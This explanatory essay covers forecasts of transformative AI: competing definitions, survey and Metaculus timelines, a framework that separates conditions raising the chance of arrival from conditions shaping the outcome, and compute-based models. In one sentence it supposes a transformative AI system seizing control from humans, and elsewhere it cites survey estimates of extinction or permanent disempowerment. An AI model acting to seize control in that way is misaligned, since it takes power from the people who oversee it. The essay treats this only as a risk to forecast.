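# Conditions that raise the probability of transformative AI and conditions that determine its outcome

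## What do forecasts of transformative AI predict?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change in human society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters try to estimate whether anyone will build it, when, and what will happen to people afterwards. More chips, more electricity and more capable models all make it more likely or bring it closer. But knowing about these factors may be of little help in predicting whether the result will be good or terrible, because that depends on other conditions, including whether developers can make their systems behave as intended and who controls those systems.

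### Definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the term two definitions on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The first is the one above, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution or more significant than either. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgment and added a longer definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any one of three descriptions:

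- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

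Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the long definition would probably meet the short one. The short definition concerns an effect, so nobody can confirm that a system meets it until the transition is under way. Most of the long definition concerns what a system can do, which an evaluator could in principle check much sooner.

*Defining unpacking transformative AI* points out that some writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, which may be very different from what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

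Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the wording Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that equals or beats an ordinary person at most jobs. Transformative AI is generally a looser requirement than either, because it doesn't require a system to match a set list of human abilities. A system that was superb at reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but could do little else, might set off a new industrial revolution without being an AGI.

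None of these terms has a stable definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions in use, including transformative AI. It also gives HLMI two meanings: machines that outperform humans at every task, and machines that match a typical human in most professions. The first is much harder to meet. In wargames held in 2024, players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

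### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who agree on a definition of transformative AI can still be predicting different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when some AI system can do the task in question, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is social change, when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states.

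In one example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". They seem to disagree, but they may both be right, because computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, when AI gains the capability, and economists the last, when it affects the economy. The time between the stages is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after the sector first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

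Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI developer Anthropic, also found large differences when it compared US adults with the company's own staff. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in the two. The groups therefore disagree a good deal about what AI will be able to do, but much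 less about how automation of their own work relates to jobs in general. Anthropic's employees are not a neutral sample, and other pairs of forecasters may differ for other reasons.

### Whether, when and what follows

Whether transformative AI arrives, when it arrives, and what follows are three separate questions, but a headline such as "AGI by 2030" can lead readers to merge them. Arrival means that transformative AI, under a stated definition, exists by a stated date. The outcome is what happens afterward: who benefits, who holds power, and whether a catastrophe occurs.

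The first two questions already come apart in a good survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually strong records in forecasting. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. Anyone who quotes "2050" alone has dropped the first answer. Put the two together and the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to about 40%, not 50%. (The sum is rough, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

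The year 2050 here is a conditional forecast: an estimate about one event on the assumption that another happens. The same device connects arrival with outcome. Let P(arrival) be the probability that transformative AI arrives by some date, and P(catastrophe given arrival) the probability of a catastrophe if it does. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe given arrival)

Someone who thinks arrival 60% likely, and who puts the chance of a catastrophe after arrival at 10%, should give the whole sequence 6%.

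The equation holds only for catastrophes that require transformative AI to arrive, such as a transformative system seizing control from humans. A terrorist could engineer a pandemic with the help of a lesser model, and Sarma and colleagues warn that systems well short of general intelligence could pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. To count catastrophes of every kind, a forecaster has to add a second term, P(no arrival) × P(catastrophe given no arrival).

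### Current forecasts

Some forecasters work from trends in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and others survey people. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its newest survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered it in December 2024. The AI Impacts figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about 1,800 to 1,900 people have answered each of the two main questions on AGI, and the figures used here date from 2026. The trade publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The earliest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines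 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published on November 10.

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, via Playtech | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% of researchers say it already has |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
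| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 (even odds) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
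| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 (even odds) |

The two AI Impacts rows are 56 years apart, with 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people and 2098 for machines being able to do every occupation. It is hard to see which occupations would be left once machines could do every task. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suggests that differences in definition and wording may be part of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also reports a large gap in the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers put the same two milestones at 2047 and 2116. A claim that "AI researchers expect it in 2042" therefore needs to specify the milestone, since the same survey also gives 2098.

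A forecast that gives a date for AGI without defining it at all is worse. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the October 2026 State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose list of predictions ends with only "AGI 2027". Benaich's team grades its own predictions each year, and Lee asks how anyone will grade this one.

Few of these thresholds are transformative AI in Karnofsky's first sense, since most concern what a system can do. The closest current figure comes from another question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, about how AI will rank among technologies by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be a bigger change, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture. The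 median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100, so the unconditional figure is nearer 20%. This comparison mixes an average with a median, but it fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything.

The 2027 forecast relies heavily on one report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four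 METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important data as proprietary. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the forecasters are calling for such a slowdown.

The later dates have problems too. The AI Impacts answers are two years old, and AI Impacts suspects that its survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before METR's report came out. Recently, people who expected faster progress have also been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Sarma and colleagues report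 that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the later reading in the table is 2030. However, questions on forecasting platforms tend to set a lower bar than surveys, because someone has to be able to settle them.

Still, some forecasts have changed little. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, which is close to the expert panel's current median for AGI. Different definitions probably explain this too, since Müller and Bostrom asked about matching a typical human and the panel was asked about beating the 90th percentile.

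Even if the definitions were settled and the early dates proved right, the third question would remain open. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents will get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, until they work as autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

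The surveys show the same spread. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years closer, and the median probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. About half of the 2024 respondents gave less than 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. On Metaculus, the forecast for human extinction within five years of AGI is 1%, but this covers a narrower event and a shorter period, and forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Metaculus users are not much more certain about milder outcomes. They expect 39.7% of the US population to be employed five years after AGI, with a range from 17.7% to 55.6%, though only 28 people have answered.

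New chips and models might give a forecaster good reason to raise P(arrival) from 60% to 95%. If the forecaster cannot say whether P(catastrophe given arrival) is closer to 2% or 50%, the probability of catastrophe still lies anywhere between about 2% and 48%.

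## How can a condition make an event likelier without deciding its outcome?

A condition is probability-raising if it makes the arrival of transformative AI more likely, or brings it sooner, and leaves the odds among outcomes after arrival unchanged. It is outcome-determining if it shifts those odds. A condition that does both is mixed. These labels are descriptive, since AI forecasters have no settled names for the categories. The distinction is older than AI forecasting. Political scientists made much the same one when they tried to explain why countries that went through the same upheaval came out of it so differently, and philosophers and statisticians have found ways to quantify it.

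### Permissive and productive conditions

In political science, a critical juncture is a period that shapes a country or an institution for much longer than the period itself lasts. In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia gives a definition from earlier work with Daniel Kelemen, in which people's choices during such a period are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome under study. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) treats contingency as the key feature, meaning that the people in charge could have chosen differently, and later history would then have been different too.

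Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, complained that scholars often used the idea of a critical juncture without working out its causal logic, and proposed splitting it into two kinds of condition. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints that normally hold things in place, so that choice or chance can make a difference. Productive conditions act while those constraints are loose and make the cases diverge. Imai (2015), in *The Ontological Development of Historical Institutionalist / Comparative Historical Analysis Approaches*, describes how the two fit together in the later, published version of Soifer's argument. A critical juncture requires both. It starts with the permissive condition, which does not determine the outcome. The productive condition then sets the direction, though it does not loosen any constraints itself.

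One history that Soifer reinterprets this way comes from Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991). In the early twentieth century, small elites ruled much of Latin America. Labor movements then grew across the region, and rulers had to deal with many organized workers who had no place in the old arrangements. This was the permissive condition. All the countries in the comparison had it, so it cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

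Rulers responded differently, and Soifer treats their response as the productive condition. In some countries, including Brazil and Chile, the state legalized unions and kept control of them. This prevented radicalism among workers, but polarized party systems developed later. In others, including Mexico and Venezuela, a political party sought workers' support, and the party system became more unified. Countries between these extremes had political deadlock or social conflict. An observer in 1900 who saw unions growing everywhere could have predicted with some confidence that politics would have to change, but would have needed to know something about the rulers to predict how it would change in Brazil or Mexico.

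Either condition can also occur alone. If constraints loosen but nobody makes, or can make, a decisive choice, the opportunity passes. If people make choices while the old constraints hold, Imai notes, the result may be gradual change. Capoccia and Kelemen also count as critical junctures "near misses," in which people considered a major change that was possible, but the old order survived. Favorable conditions can last for decades without producing change. In Thomas Ertman's history of the 1832 Reform Act, which Capoccia summarizes, there had been demand for parliamentary reform among both the British public and the elite since the mid-eighteenth century, but reform came only after a series of decisions by a few politicians, including Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington.

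The origin of the productive condition in Soifer's scheme is open to argument. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons reexamined the Latin American case and found an earlier difference between the countries. Elites with their own power base in the countryside were strong enough to legalize unions on their own terms, while elites without one needed workers' votes. Imai illustrates their point with a stone that breaks a glass bottle only because the glass was already fragile. So a condition that determines the outcome of an upheaval may have existed for years beforehand without making a visible difference.

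Rulers' choices decided a good deal in Latin America, but an outcome can also be one that nobody intended. Stathis Kalyvas found that both the Catholic Church and conservative politicians had opposed creating the religious parties that formed in Western Europe in the late nineteenth century. The parties resulted from moves that each side made in response to liberal attacks on the Church.

Some events belong in both of Soifer's categories. *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck 2022) describes John Ikenberry's work on the international settlements that followed 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989. A major war destroys the existing order and gives states a chance to build another. What they build depends partly on whether they are democracies, which seems to be purely a productive condition. It also depends on how unequal in power the states are after the war, which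 the war itself strongly affects. The war is therefore a mixed condition, since it creates the opportunity and also affects what states do with it.

The parallel with AI is inexact. The arrival of transformative AI is the closest match to Soifer's opening, so chips and electricity correspond to whatever made the labor movements grow. Historians can also compare many countries that faced the same upheaval, whereas transformative AI will probably arrive only once. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney reason about a single case by imagining many possible versions of it, so that an event with a probability of 80% happens in 80% of the versions. Similarly, P(catastrophe given arrival) is the share of possible futures with transformative AI that contain a catastrophe.

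Collier and Munck report that critics of the critical juncture approach say it exaggerates sudden breaks and neglects slow, cumulative change. AI may transform society in many small steps, with no short period that could be called a juncture. That would weaken the historical analogy but matter much less for a forecast, because a gradual process can still meet a stated definition of arrival by a stated date.

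### A worked example

In *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970), the philosopher Patrick Suppes started from the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable. It does not have to guarantee the effect. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. In symbols, C is a candidate cause of E if C comes first and

P(E given C) > P(E given not C)

A condition can be associated with a higher probability of an event without causing it. A storm is more probable when a barometer is falling, but the barometer does not cause the storm. Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) gives the usual solution, which is to compare cases in which the other causes of the effect are the same. Among days with the same air pressure, the barometer reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm. Similarly, news of a large order for chips might lead someone to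 revise a forecast of AI's outcome only because the order is a clue to how governments are behaving. That would not show that the chips themselves affect the outcome.

Now suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 0.5 chance of arriving by some date, and puts the chance of a catastrophe after arrival at 0.2. The chance of both is 0.10. (All the numbers are invented, and "catastrophe" still means only those that require transformative AI.) The forecaster then considers three conditions:

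- **X:** the supply of chips and power grows as planned.
- **Y:** developers can verify what a system was trained to do.
- **Z:** companies get into a race, which brings in more money and cuts testing short.

For X and Y the forecaster also works out what happens if the condition fails.

| | P(arrival) | P(catastrophe given arrival) | P(catastrophe) | Odds of catastrophe after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
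| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 to 4 |
| X holds | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 to 4 |
| X fails | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1 to 4 |
| Y holds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 to 9 |
| Y fails | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 3 to 7 |
| Z holds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 3 to 7 |

The supply of chips and power is a probability-raising condition. If it grows as planned, the chance of a catastrophe from transformative AI rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the chance of an arrival without a catastrophe rises by the same proportion, from 0.40 to 0.56. Catastrophe becomes more likely only because transformative AI is more likely to arrive. If it does arrive, the chance of a catastrophe is still one in five.

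Verification is outcome-determining because it halves the chance that an arrival ends in catastrophe without affecting whether transformative AI arrives. The P(catastrophe) column alone doesn't show how much verification differs from a chip shortage, since they lower the chance of catastrophe to similar levels, 0.05 and 0.06. But the chance that transformative AI arrives and goes well is 0.45 with verification and only 0.24 with a shortage.

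The race is a mixed condition because it multiplies the chance of arrival by 1.4 and the chance of a catastrophe after arrival by 1.5. Together, these effects multiply the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2.1. The first effect alone would raise that chance by 0.04 and the second alone by 0.05, but both raise it by 0.11 rather than 0.09, because the higher risk after arrival also applies to the added chance of arrival.

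Forecasters can check numbers like these because the baseline should be the average of the forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. The figures for the chip supply and for verification fit if each condition has a 50% chance. A race must be less likely than that, because half of 0.21 is already more than the baseline of 0.10. If the chance of a race is one in four, the figures are consistent with a chance of arrival without a race of about 0.43 and a chance of catastrophe after such an arrival of about 0.15.

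### Switches and dials

A shortage of verification tools and a plentiful supply of chips both make a catastrophe more probable, so on Suppes's account both are candidate causes of it. James Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010) draws a finer distinction. What a listener hears on a radio depends on both the on/off switch and the tuning dial, but the switch only determines whether there is any sound, while the dial determines which station plays. Woodward would call the dial the more specific cause because its different settings lead to different results.

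Paul Griffiths and colleagues turned this into a quantity in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015). Imagine somebody setting the cause by hand, over and over, and recording the effect each time. Specificity is the amount of information that the setting gives about the effect:

specificity = Σ p(c) Σ p(e given c) × log₂ [ p(e given c) / p(e) ]

Here c runs over the settings of the cause, e runs over the possible effects, and p(e) is how often each effect occurs across all the settings. Information theorists call this quantity mutual information and measure it in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If every setting leads to the same mix of effects, the score is zero.

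Suppose a radio is on half the time and picks up eight stations equally often. Only the switch carries information about whether there is sound (one bit). While the radio is on, only the dial carries information about which station is playing (three bits, because 2³ = 8). Griffiths and colleagues were interested in the same contrast in genetics. A cell can't make messenger RNA without the enzyme RNA polymerase, but which RNA it makes depends mainly on the DNA sequence.

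Applied to the worked example, with each condition as likely as not, the measure gives these results:

| | Information about whether AI arrives | Information about the outcome, among futures where it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and power supply (X) | 0.119 bits | 0 |
| Verification (Y) | 0 | 0.047 bits |

The pattern is the same as in the radio example, but all the numbers are small. A forecaster who learned that verification works would still be unsure what will happen.

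Combining the two columns would be misleading. Suppose a single effect had three possible values: no arrival, arrival with a catastrophe, and arrival without one. The chip supply would then score 0.119 bits and verification 0.023, because half of the futures contain no arrival for verification to influence. Chips would appear five times as specific as verification, although they don't affect what follows arrival.

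The score also depends on how often the cause varies. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only when each setting of the cause has a probability. If nobody ever turns a radio off, its switch carries no information, even though turning it would still silence the radio. Similarly, if verification were certain to work, its score would be zero, yet losing it would still triple the chance of a catastrophe after arrival. A low score can therefore mean either that a condition hardly matters or that it matters a great deal but its setting is already known.

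A condition can determine an outcome with only two settings, as a railway switch determines where a train goes, so the comparison to a dial is also slightly misleading. Collier and Munck trace research on critical junctures back to Max Weber, who wrote of historical "switchmen" choosing the tracks that events would follow.

### One rate for each outcome

So far the example has had a fixed deadline and no dates. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, can add the dates. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Medical researchers often study events that rule each other out, since a patient who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer. They handle these "competing risks" by giving each cause of death its own hazard rate.

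Arrival can be split up in the same way, by what it leads to. Let λ₁ be the rate of arrivals that lead to a catastrophe and λ₂ the rate of arrivals that do not. The catastrophe itself may come years after the arrival. If both rates are constant, then over T years

P(arrival) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)T)

P(catastrophe given arrival) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The chance of arrival depends only on the sum of the rates, and the odds among outcomes depend only on their ratio. A condition that multiplies both rates by the same number therefore changes the chance and date of arrival but not the odds among outcomes.

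With a deadline ten years away, the baseline forecast corresponds to a rate of about 1.4% a year for arrivals that lead to a catastrophe and 5.5% a year for the rest. If chips and power grow as planned, both rates go up by a factor of 1.74. The chance of arrival within ten years becomes 0.7, and the point at which arrival is as likely as not moves from ten years away to a little under six. A fifth of arrivals still lead to a catastrophe. (This assumes that the ratio stays the same from year to year. If it drifts, an earlier date can change the odds too.)

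Verification halves λ₁, to about 0.7% a year, but it must also raise λ₂, to 6.2%, or the sum would fall and arrival would become less likely. In the example, verification makes arrivals that would have gone badly go well, without changing their dates. If developers instead abandoned the systems they found to be dangerous and didn't replace them, λ₁ would halve and λ₂ would stay the same. The chance of a catastrophe after arrival would drop to about 0.11, but the chance of arrival within ten years would also drop, from 0.5 to 0.46, which makes this a mixed condition. Many safety measures that seem only to determine the outcome could also be mixed conditions, because developers can find a problem without fixing it.

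The race raises λ₁ by a factor of 2.6 and λ₂ by a factor of 1.5, so the probability of a good arrival within ten years rises from 0.40 to 0.49. A company in the race could truthfully cite that increase, and its critics could truthfully reply that the probability of a catastrophe if AI arrives has risen from 0.20 to 0.30.

### How much does a condition have to decide?

In the example, verification only partly determines the outcome. If it fails, 30% of arrivals end in a catastrophe, and if it works, 10% still do. If it completely determined the outcome, those figures would be 100% and 0%. Real conditions will fall somewhere between having no effect and deciding the outcome completely, and a forecaster can report how far a condition shifts the odds instead of arguing about whether it counts as determining the outcome. Here, the odds of a catastrophe after arrival are almost four times as high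 if verification fails as if it works.

García-Montoya and Mahoney also treat causal importance as a matter of degree. They differ slightly from Soifer in that they allow a single event to have both a permissive and a productive role. The permissive role is how necessary the event was for the outcome, and the productive role is how sufficient it was. To count as causally important, an event must score well above 50% on at least one of these and well above zero on both.

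Suppose the following percentages are shares of possible futures. Verification fails in 75% of the futures that contain a catastrophe, and 15% of the futures in which it fails contain one. Chips and power are plentiful in 70% of the futures that contain a catastrophe, and 14% of the futures in which they are plentiful contain one. Both conditions therefore count as causally important for a catastrophe, to nearly the same degree. They differ when the catastrophes are compared with all the futures in which transformative AI arrives. Chips and power are plentiful in 70% of both groups, but verification fails in 75% of the catastrophes and only 50% of the arrivals.

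How a condition is classified also depends on the list of outcomes. James Mahoney's study of Central America, another of the histories in Imai, has three outcomes. Countries whose nineteenth-century governments pushed through radical land reform and marginalized the peasants ended up with military authoritarian regimes. Where the government reformed gradually and protected peasants, a democracy developed. Where foreign intervention derailed reform, the country kept a traditional dictatorship. Whether a country had radical reform or foreign intervention makes no difference if countries are sorted only into democracies and dictatorships, because both led to dictatorship, but it matters a lot if the list separates military authoritarian regimes from traditional dictatorships.

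The example has only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, but the second includes very different results. Suppose that in 40% of arrivals many people share the benefits, in another 40% a few companies end up with most of the power, and in the remaining 20% there is a catastrophe. Now add a condition, perhaps that several companies have the leading systems instead of one, that changes the first two figures to 60% and 20% and leaves catastrophe at 20%. This condition counts as strongly outcome-determining if the first two results are listed separately, but as having no effect on the outcome if they are grouped together as "no catastrophe".

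If a condition leaves the odds unchanged on a detailed list of outcomes, it also leaves them unchanged on any shorter list that merges some of the entries. But a condition that leaves the odds unchanged on a short list may shift them on a more detailed one. For example, the supply of chips could double without making a catastrophe after transformative AI arrives any more or less likely, and still affect who holds power if most of the new chips go to one country. A forecaster who claims that the chip supply only raises the probability of transformative AI should therefore specify the list of outcomes.

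## How do compute, infrastructure and capability gains change the chance of arrival?

Developers have made AI systems more capable partly by training them with more compute, so forecasters have tried to predict from the growth of compute when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares this to heating water. At 150°F the water isn't bubbling, but someone who knows it has warmed from 70°F and that water boils at 212°F can predict that it will boil.

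Tracking how impressive AI systems are would be more direct than tracking compute, but Karnofsky thinks it is unreliable. AI doesn't acquire abilities in the order that people do. Computers played chess at a superhuman level long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. Researchers also disagree about what is impressive, and Karnofsky has often heard one call a result huge while another called it minor. Compute is easier to measure, but nobody knows how much of it transformative AI would require.

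### Guessing how much compute is enough

The earliest compute-based forecasts used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered this method by estimating how many operations a brain performs each second and asking when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted that this would happen in 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

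Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked a different question in 2020. A computer as fast as a brain can't do much until someone trains it, so Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* tried to estimate how much compute the training would take. There was no single good answer, so Cotra used several guesses. The lowest came from the computation that one human brain performs as it grows up, and the highest from the computation in the whole evolution of animal brains. The method has four steps:

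1. List several guesses at the compute needed to train transformative AI.
2. Give each guess a weight, which is the probability that it is about right.
3. Project how much compute a developer could afford for one training run in each future year. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute, so they count as extra compute. Forecasters call the total "effective compute".
4. For each year, add up the weights of all the guesses that affordable compute has reached.

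In symbols, if wᵢ is the weight on guess i, Rᵢ is the compute that it requires, and C(t) is the effective compute that a developer can afford in year t, then

P(arrival by year t) = the sum of wᵢ over every guess with Rᵢ ≤ C(t)

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a developer can afford 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and that this amount grows tenfold every two years.

| Compute required (operations) | Weight | Affordable in | Chance of arrival by then |
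|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 20% | 2027 | 20% |
| 10³⁰ | 35% | 2033 | 55% |
| 10³³ | 25% | 2039 | 80% |
| 10³⁸ | 10% | 2049 | 90% |
| No affordable amount is enough | 10% | Never | 90% |

Cotra spread each guess over a range of values, so the probability of transformative AI rose smoothly, reaching 50% in 2050. Karnofsky, who found this the most informative forecast available, gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

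Nothing in the table describes how anyone will build transformative AI. The forecaster doesn't have to know which algorithm will work, only how much compute a working algorithm is likely to need. More chips still raise the probability, because they bring the dates in the third column forward. If effective compute grew tenfold every year instead of every two years, developers would reach 10³⁰ operations in 2029 and the chance of arrival by 2030 would be 55% instead of 20%. The table also contains no information about what the system would do once it existed, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate P(catastrophe given arrival). (Compute may affect the outcome in other ways, through takeoff speed and through who owns the chips.)

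The same arithmetic makes the method fragile. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing how Cotra's model had fared, pointed out that one badly estimated parameter can ruin the whole forecast. For example, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a successor to Cotra's, originally gave 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer growth rates the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

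### From brains to benchmarks

Davidson's model and GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, keep Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement but add a feedback loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks. As AI automates more of these tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, which allows AI to automate still more.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, bases its forecasts on METR's measurements of "time horizon" rather than on the brain. An AI system's time horizon is the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The forecaster chooses the time horizon at which AI could replace all of a leading company's programmers, and the model estimates how much effective compute it will take to reach it.

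The model allows for several factors that a straight extension of the trend would leave out. A slowdown in chip production, investment or hiring could bend the trend downward, while AI's own help with research could bend it upward. The trend may also steepen by itself, because a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. The model runs many simulations with different settings, then estimates how long AI would take to acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and so replace the human researchers as well.

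With median settings, the new model gave December 2031 for a "superhuman coder", a system as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The group's previous model had given January 2027. Most of the five-year change came from improvements to the model. About two years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding, partly because the old model hadn't properly allowed for diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that researchers need for experiments, and new estimates of other parameters each added about a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change as a delay to a "doom timeline", and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, did say that things seemed to be going somewhat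 slower than in the "AI 2027" scenario.

In 2026 forecast dates moved back toward the present. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New systems had kept to the fast trend in time horizons seen since 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought such automation required from three years to one.

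*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways of setting the requirement, company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

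That date depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 and keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers would push the date back to May 2029. After weighing everything, the three forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

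In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by that month. In the median simulation, AI could replace human researchers by February 2027. The date was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because this ruled out some of the steepest paths. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

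| Model | Main basis | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Compute needed to train a brain | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, original settings | The same, with AI speeding up research | AGI | 2040 |
| GATE | The same, with AI speeding up research | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Time horizon | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Time horizon, uplift and revenue | AI replaces a company's programmers | November 2027 to January 2030 |
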